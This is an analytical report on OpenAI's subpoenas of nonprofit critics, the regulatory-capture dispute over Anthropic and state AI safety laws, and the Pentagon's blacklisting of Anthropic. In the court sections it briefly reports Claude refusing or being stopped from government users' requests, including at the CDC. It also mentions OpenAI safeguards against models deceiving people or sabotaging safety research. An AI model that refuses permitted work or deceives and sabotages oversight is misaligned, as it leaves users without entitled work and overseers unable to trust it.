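*OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a federal magistrate judge had already blocked further discovery in late August on Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any part Meta had played in it, saying those questions had to wait. According to Field, the judge was reconsidering an earlier permission after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". The decision undercut the requests about the bid and Meta, but the judge did not find that OpenAI had tried to intimidate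 the nonprofits.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was also uneasy. He wrote on X in October that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company but warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam had no reason to exaggerate OpenAI's faults, so his reaction is better evidence that the demands looked excessive than the recipients' complaints are.

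### What the subpoenas cost

The legal bills could have been larger. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or even tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston also found a lawyer, and learned that he did not have to produce everything OpenAI had asked for. Without such help, a $20,000 bill would have taken more than a quarter of the annual income of a group as small as The Midas Project.

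Free lawyers don't replace lost staff time. Encode had to deal with the subpoenas in the last weeks of the debate over SB 53, and Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he held back most of the story until Newsom signed SB 53 because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation had a similar complaint about the restructuring, saying that reporters were writing about the subpoenas when the important question was what would happen to OpenAI's charitable assets.

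The subpoenas may also discourage sources from talking to critics. Johnston's group had helped produce The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. Encode had worked on a bill that protects whistleblowers, and people inside AI companies may well have spoken to it in private. If such people think a company can obtain their messages, they may stop talking. This would be a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech because they fear the consequences. Encode refused to hand over any documents and Johnston avoided producing the full set, so OpenAI probably learned little about their sources. No source has publicly said that the subpoenas deterred them, but people who decided not to talk would have no reason to say so publicly.

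The most unusual cost was difficulty getting insurance. After the subpoena, Johnston tried to buy cover for legal costs. He says every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. Johnston is the only source for this, and he didn't say whether he had looked for cover before. A one-person group that regularly criticises rich companies might have struggled to find an insurer anyway. But the refusal that cited the dispute links the subpoena fairly directly to a loss.

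The effects of a refusal like this could last much longer than the subpoena. When a nonprofit applies for liability insurance, the insurer usually asks about past legal disputes and often about earlier refusals, so the episode could affect The Midas Project's later applications too. The insurer also has to guess how likely the group is to end up in court again. The end of the Musk case doesn't reduce that risk much, because Johnston still criticises companies that can afford to sue. Without cover, a group has to consider the cost of a lawsuit each time it publishes an accusation, and people with savings to protect may decline to join its board. But an insurer can change its mind at any time, and a dispute that ended without a claim against the group should look less worrying after a few years.

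### After the subpoenas

OpenAI seems to have stopped pursuing the documents before the trial. Encode sent a formal objection, and Calvin said in October 2025 that OpenAI had not replied. Kwon said the lawyers' exchanges had been civil but complained that most of the company's questions remained unanswered. He added, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that."

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late (Fortune, 2026). The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether the subpoenas had been proper. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second phase on antitrust claims. Since the magistrate judge had only postponed discovery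 on the takeover bid, a second phase might let OpenAI return to some of its questions. OpenAI still maintains on its website that Musk and "his intermediaries" ran a smear campaign against it, but on that page it accuses none of the seven nonprofits of taking part.

The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The groups did worse in the fight over OpenAI's restructuring, which the company completed that October. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it in return for 20 concessions, and the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), which Encode and LASST had supported, called the result "a major loss for the public". The subpoenas took up some of the critics' time in the weeks before that decision. It is impossible to say whether this changed the decision, though the attorneys general had their own lawyers and had been reviewing the plan for months.

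The groups continued to speak out. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the law that OpenAI had asked Encode about, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. OpenAI's plan called for extra safeguards on models with that rating, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

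OpenAI denied breaking the law, and Nolan (2026) describes its defence in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It admitted that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Calvin, by then also Encode's vice president of state affairs, publicly disputed that the wording was ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

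Six months after OpenAI subpoenaed them, two people were publicly accusing it of breaking its own safety plan. Whether or not they were right about the model, this is good evidence that the subpoenas did not silence them for long. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain published another critical report, which questioned whether the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee OpenAI had any staff to do so. But these were determined critics with lawyers and press contacts. Johnston himself wrote that the subpoena might have worked if he had been "a bit more green, or a bit more easily intimidated", and nobody can count the less experienced people who saw what happened to him and chose another subject.

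Publicity helped the targets, though perhaps less than it seemed at the time. Calvin's account spread widely on October 10, 2025, and drew support from former OpenAI employees and from Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who often criticises safety advocates. OpenAI had to explain itself in public, which may make it and other companies more careful about subpoenaing small critics. But Newsom had already signed SB 53, Encode had already refused to hand anything over, and Kwon defended the subpoenas instead of apologising.

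The attention may even have done The Midas Project some harm. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* reports that Johnston attributed the insurance refusals to news coverage of the group's part in the lawsuit. Johnston was still speaking publicly about OpenAI in 2026, but it is unclear whether he has found an insurer.

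## The accusation that AI safety rules are regulatory capture

OpenAI suspected that its nonprofit critics were working for a competitor. Opponents of AI safety laws similarly suspect Anthropic of supporting those laws to gain an advantage over the other companies they cover. They say the rules would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Part of this accusation concerns motives, which are hard to check. The rest concerns who bears the cost of complying, which the text of the laws largely settles.

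### How a rule can help a company it regulates

Some costs of obeying a rule are fixed, so a company pays roughly the same amount whatever its size. A safety report takes lawyers, engineers and perhaps an outside auditor whether the product has ten thousand users or a hundred million. If the report costs $1 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 10% for a company with $10 million, which could be more than the smaller company's entire profit.

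A safety rule that applies to both a large company and a small one helps the large one only if it gains more from weaker competition than it spends on compliance. Suppose compliance costs the large company $1 million, and the small company, which has $10 million in sales, gives up and loses all its customers to the large one. If the large company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it gains $2 million. After paying for compliance, it is $1 million better off, so it has a good commercial reason to lobby for the rule.

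Managers can sincerely fear what their industry is building and still profit from a rule against it, so Albergotti's judgement that Clark and Amodei are sincere doesn't refute the regulatory capture argument. But a company that profits from a rule may have supported it for other reasons. The more useful test is whether a particular rule puts heavy costs on small companies.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt

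California's SB 53 applies only to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, including publishing safety plans, fall only on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Other frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about new models and reporting serious incidents. New York's legislature originally defined a large developer in the RAISE Act as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing, but Governor Hochul and legislators agreed to use California's revenue threshold instead.

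With an exemption like this, the small company in the example pays nothing and keeps its customers. The large company pays $1 million and gains no sales, so the law leaves it $1 million worse off. The revenue threshold also limits the share of revenue that a fixed cost can take, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue for any company above the threshold. Compliance would have to cost at least $50 million a year before a large developer faced the 10% burden that drove out the small company.

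The compute threshold also excludes most startups. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 69 million hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $139 million at a rent of $2 an hour. The speed and the rent are rough assumptions, but a company with $10 million in revenue could not train such a model without very rich investors.

So SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture in its usual form, and the industry's behaviour supports this conclusion. If the law had favoured large developers, several of them should have wanted it, but Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

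A subtler version of the charge is that Anthropic wanted to burden its large rivals. It had already published a safety plan of the kind SB 53 requires, so the law burdened it less than it would a big company without one. This is possible, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published such plans, so any advantage over them was probably small.

The leading companies' influence over standards is a more serious concern. SB 53 lets each developer write its own plan, and officials judging whether a plan is adequate will naturally compare it with what those companies do. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and that office will hear most often from the companies with the most policy staff. Regulators can come to share those companies' views even if the law exempts every startup.

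A legislature can also lower the thresholds, and even without a vote, the compute threshold becomes easier to reach as computing gets cheaper. If the price fell by 30% a year, the $139 million training run would cost about $23 million after five years. More small developers would then have to meet the lighter duties, although the revenue threshold would still exempt them from the heavier ones. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, so companies will have regular chances to argue for a threshold that suits them.

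### From Altman's licences to Sacks's post

The accusation fitted the proposals of 2023 better. In May of that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. A company that needs a licence can't sell its product until an agency approves it, and a startup may run out of money while it waits. In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. Meta also had a stake, because it let anyone download its models and a licensing system might have stopped that. Politico suggested much the same that month in its investigation of the Horizon fellows, although Clark had already publicly opposed licensing.

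In a 2025 speech, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The speech also reflected a belief, then common among Trump officials, that fears about AI's capabilities were greatly exaggerated. Sacks repeated Vance's suspicion when he attacked Anthropic that autumn.

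Sacks made this accusation on October 14, 2025, in reply to a post by Clark. He called Anthropic's warnings a regulatory capture strategy and said the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). That is a claim about effects as well as motives, and it fits SB 53 badly for the reasons above. It may fit other state AI bills better, but Anthropic's name was attached mainly to SB 53.

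Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. According to The Decoder, he said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress on one. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, much as labels do for food and medicine. Without modest rules now, he warned, the country might later get restrictive ones like those he thought had held back nuclear power.

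Amodei answered a week later with a long statement about "inaccurate claims", in which he tried to find common ground with the administration by praising Vance's recent remarks on AI. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". As an independent witness Hoffman was not much use, because Greylock had invested in Anthropic, as he acknowledged. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Sacks responded by calling Hoffman a funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Neither man said much about what SB 53 required. (Sacks is a venture capitalist too, so anyone who discounts Hoffman for his investments should treat Sacks's concern for startups with similar caution.)

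Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use. His colleague Sriram Krishnan accused a broader "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to make law for the whole country. Krishnan was partly right about California's influence. A company that changes how it develops models to satisfy California is unlikely to keep a second, laxer process for everyone else, so one state can affect practice everywhere. That would be true even if nobody at Anthropic stood to gain from it.

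### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic's position changed in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that transparency laws had been right for their time but were no longer enough. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models more like aircraft, with mandatory testing and audits, and to have the power to block or reverse a release. This position was much closer to the licensing that Clark had opposed three years earlier, and it made the capture argument harder to dismiss. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

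The dispute resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied in a post that the company tries to design rules that slow frontier developers and help their smaller competitors. He said many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or applied only to the most advanced models. The thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, at least, support his claim.

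Sacks answered that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would have to wait for approval and the United States would fall behind China. This objection is different from regulatory capture. Waiting for approval would delay Anthropic's models too, and if the delay is bad because China would overtake everyone, it can't also be a plan to make Anthropic dominant.

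Kahn (2026) accepted in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that large firms find compliance easier, but denied that this was a reason to have no rules. Kahn argued that big restaurant chains cope with food safety laws better than family businesses do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison rebuts the claim that any regulation kills competition, but it applies less well to an industry with only a few leading companies, where losing even one challenger would matter more than losing one restaurant.

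On September 12 Amodei called for slower AI development and said the government would need to allow companies to discuss it. Sacks replied that they should slow down by themselves. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. From a startup's point of view, liability is a reasonable alternative because it avoids the fixed cost of applying for approval. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of being sued would do little to deter a small developer from taking a risk that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

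Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluation group that Amodei had named as a possible outside inspector. A few days later he suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the new push for AI rules, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). By this point the charge covered a nonprofit and a departing employee as well as the company. It is also difficult to refute in this form, because both people who agree with Anthropic and people who leave it in protest can be accused of helping it.

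Trump's explanation was nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He asked why AI executives would want regulation that, if strongly implemented, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and a rule that bankrupts Anthropic doesn't protect it from competition. Both could be right only if a weak rule would entrench the large companies and a strong one would ruin them, and neither man has said how strong a rule would have to be to ruin them.

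The latest version of the dispute concerns the plan Amodei published on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It outlines frontier AI legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and slower development at the frontier. Amodei still opposes a general pause. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that he suggested letting the government block training or releases and requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

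Sacks again called this regulatory capture, and this time gave the full economic argument. He wrote that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell only one family of models, but that they wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses are starting to use. His second point extends the simple example, because the cost applies to each model instead of each company. If testing costs $1 million per model, a developer that sells one model to everybody pays $1 million. A thousand businesses that each build their own would pay $1 billion in total, so most would probably buy from the large developer instead.

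Whether this would happen depends on where Congress set the threshold. Amodei's outline is for frontier legislation, and thresholds like California's should exempt nearly all of those custom models. A business that adapts a very large model it has downloaded might still be covered, because SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training together with that used for any later changes. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that addressed this worry would need a much lower threshold, and Sacks would then have a strong case. Amodei has said only that he wants rules that "leave room" for such models while dealing with their particular risks.

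Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that when the September essay appeared, Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every developer has to wait between models, the leader has a better chance of staying ahead. This argument is better than most versions of the capture charge because exempting startups wouldn't remove that benefit. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine and wanted regulation himself, but did not want the industry to police itself. On the other side, Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed releases and put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Slowing down alone gives its several strong competitors a chance to catch up.

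### The antitrust suit

The suspicion also turned into a lawsuit on September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026) describes their theory in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, an Associated Press report. The plaintiffs argue that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly restrict competition, much as they would by agreeing on a price, and that subscribers get less for their money.

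The main evidence is what the companies' leaders wrote publicly on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably to Amodei's essay within the day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and asked the government to support an international effort.

To win, the subscribers have to show that the companies agreed to do something. Praising a competitor's essay is not obviously an agreement, and each company could say it was only expressing an opinion about policy. Two statements help the subscribers a little. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written by Anthropic's chief executive, says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman then said that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for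 an antitrust exemption to begin. He may have meant work that OpenAI could do by itself, but the subscribers' lawyers will take him to mean work with competitors.

The plaintiffs have been careful not to object to a company slowing down by its own decision, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for a law that would harm the companies' competitors, so a suit over the lobbying alone would probably have failed. The case therefore threatens private cooperation on safety, which companies fall back on when Congress passes nothing, but it doesn't directly threaten support for safety laws.

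The critics have also left the companies few options. Five days before the suit, Sacks had told them that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", without any waiver. The subscribers say such an agreement is illegal. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from antitrust law.

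None of the four companies had responded when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing. It is unclear what they have since argued in court, and the suit does not seem to have produced a ruling on whether there was an agreement. The legal bill will be trivial for companies of this size. The suit would do more harm if it led lawyers to tell safety researchers not to discuss training schedules or dangerous test results with their counterparts elsewhere. There is no public example of that yet. The leading developers signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on September 29, after the suit was filed, so it has not prevented cooperation that the government arranges.

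The suit also may not be part of the backlash against AI safety. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between technology companies controlled its safety, and Sacks does not talk about AI that way. Class-action lawyers look for public statements by rich companies that might amount to an agreement, and four chief executives and founders made such statements on September 12. It is fair to say that Amodei's call for a slowdown caused the suit, but there is no evidence that opponents of AI regulation did.

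### Whether the accusation sticks

Experiments suggest that accusing a scientist of bad motives can lower people's opinion of a claim as much as criticizing the evidence. Barnes and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, showed scientific claims to 439 college students and, in a second experiment, to 199 adults. Some people read a criticism of the evidence for a claim, some read an attack on the scientist who made it, and some read both. The personal attacks lowered people's opinion of the claims about as much as the criticisms of the evidence did, and an alleged conflict of interest lowered it about as much as alleged fraud.

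Even a good answer to the accusation may not repair the harm. Emily Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016) reports experiments in which people read something damaging about a politician and then a correction. They believed the correction, but even when it came immediately, they still thought less of the politician than people who had never seen the false charge. Thorson gives two explanations. The bad impression can be stronger than the correction. Or people may reason that a politician who attracts one false accusation has probably done something else wrong. They were more inclined to reason this way when the charge suited their existing political views.

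If AI companies are like Thorson's politicians, Clark could persuade a Republican congressional aide that SB 53 exempts startups and still leave the aide trusting Anthropic less than before Sacks's post. But there are good reasons not to apply the results too directly. Thorson studied false charges, and Anthropic does have a commercial interest in AI rules. No correction can remove that interest, and it is sensible to become more sceptical after learning of it. The students in the study by Barnes and colleagues were also judging unfamiliar scientists on a page or a screen, whereas a senator has met Amodei, employs people to check his claims and hears from his competitors every week. Neither study shows whether the effect would survive a year of such contact.

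Public opinion does not provide a clear test either. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) cites a poll from autumn 2026 in which most Americans saw AI as bad for society. That result concerns AI in general and does not show whether people trust a developer more or less when it asks for regulation. Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's hostility. Amodei blamed a "crisis of trust", and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to show some people a company's call for rules, show others the same call with Sacks's accusation attached, and survey both groups again some months later.

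Anthropic faces plenty of distrust in Washington, but much of it has causes other than the accusation of regulatory capture. Curi reports that administration officials were angry in October 2026 because Amodei had attended a meeting with Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies concerned after finishing its reviews. The company had also fallen out with the Pentagon and put money into the midterm elections, and it would have lost allies over either one even if nobody had accused it of regulatory capture.

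Anthropic's draft safety bill did further damage that month. It would have overridden state AI laws, a step Anthropic had broadly opposed, and it defined a catastrophe as an incident that caused at least 50 deaths, which critics found callous. The complaint about the definition was rather unfair, since California and other states already define AI catastrophes by the number of deaths. The complaint about state laws was more damaging because the bill looked like what Sacks had predicted, with a large company asking Washington to replace several rules it had not helped to write with one that it had. Anthropic said it accepted overriding state laws only alongside rigorous federal rules, and one of its senior policy officials withdrew parts of the bill. Curi reports that this made people in Washington trust the company less.

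State legislators seem to have paid the accusation less attention. New York enacted the RAISE Act two months after Sacks's post, and Amodei lists a similar Illinois law among those Anthropic helped to pass in 2026. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the November plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly, even though OpenAI's leaders and Hassabis had called for limits on AI the same day. Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after the first essay on pacing, but this is weak evidence of harm, because Congress had not passed a general AI safety law in the years before Sacks's post either.

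## Anthropic's exclusion from US government work

State legislators could ignore Washington's distrust of Anthropic, but the company also sold its AI model, Claude, to the federal government. In March 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic a risk to national security and began removing Claude from its systems. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented. The dispute began over two limits in a contract, and the courts disagree about whether it was about anything more.

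### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, apparently without complaint about its performance. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed history. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter or switch off a model it had delivered.

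In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording to be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services, in a memorandum in which he promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two. Dario Amodei defended them to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, by saying that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with killing and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon answered that the law already limits what soldiers may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits.

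The emails between Amodei and Michael were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Meanwhile, both sides argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and in February he spoke to the New York Times about the same subject. Hegseth said he would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

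The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats are somewhat inconsistent, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military can't do without it. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

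The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The formal designations followed on March 3.

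Agencies that would not have used Claude to aim weapons also obeyed. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

### The two laws

A supply-chain risk is normally the danger that somebody will tamper with a product before it reaches the buyer, such as a foreign spy agency hiding code in a router. Hegseth used two laws written to address this danger, so the dispute went to two different courts.

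The older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, grew out of concern in 2010 about attacks on military computer networks. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. He must first determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which other measures he considered and why he rejected them. A company can challenge the decision in an ordinary federal trial court.

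The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, specifically section 4713 of title 41. Its definition of supply chain risk covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, so the government doesn't have to show that the supplier is an adversary. An excluded company has 60 days to take its case to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9.

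### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin, who sits in San Francisco, suspended the orders before her on March 26 and issued her final ruling on them on August 27. Anthropic's central claim was retaliation. To prove it, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same thing even without the speech.

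Lin found that it had not proved this. Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years without calling them a security risk, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the argument became public. On March 4, two days after writing that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

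She also found that the designation broke section 3252. The law is aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The file contained no evidence that Hegseth had considered a milder measure, such as buying from another company. He had given Anthropic no chance to reply before he acted, which violated its right to due process. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

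Lin wrote in her ruling that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier, and her order allows agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Anthropic welcomed the decision and said it wanted to work productively with the government.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had signalled its view on April 8, when it refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military suppliers during a war.

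On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk of the kind the law covers. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation then under way overseas. Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

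The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supports more regulation of AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

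The courts differed partly because they were judging different things. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and an attempted boycott by private companies, which are hard to defend as protection for military computers. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's control of its own supply chain, under a law with a broader definition. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because both courts were considering decisions that the same official made on the same day, based largely on Michael's memo, and they still reached different conclusions about why he made them.

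They also read some of the facts differently. The file before Lin included one example of Claude refusing government work, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. She noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security customers, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin's account of these details is more convincing. The D.C. Circuit's caution about second-guessing a defence secretary in wartime supports letting him choose his software, but it is weak evidence about his motives.

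### What is still barred

The table shows the four measures and what the courts have done with them.

| Measure | What it stopped | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | Use of Anthropic's products anywhere in the federal government | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under section 3252 | Supply of Claude for national security systems | Lin struck it down |
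| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems, by the department or its contractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

The surviving measure alone keeps Anthropic out of military work. Contractors may use Claude for their other customers, but not in what they supply to the Pentagon. The Treasury and NASA may use Claude.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a post on an AI news blog, the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear it, because the circuit had reversed rulings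 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and they don't show how often the court denies such requests.

The government appealed Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios expected another appeal after her August decision, though it is unclear whether the government has filed one. There is no sign of a settlement.

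### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic's largest loss figures are forecasts. It told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". According to Reuters, the company says the designation has already cost it billions. This claim is harder to accept, because the full set of measures was in force for less than four weeks before Lin suspended most of them. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation rose afterwards. Lin reasonably gave this little weight, since her order was protecting the company by then.

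The observed losses are smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the orders meant for them. Anthropic also lost its direct business with the Pentagon under the 2025 agreement, which had been worth at most about $100 million a year. That is at most a twentieth of the billions it feared losing, so the boycott threatened Anthropic far more than the end of its own agreement did.

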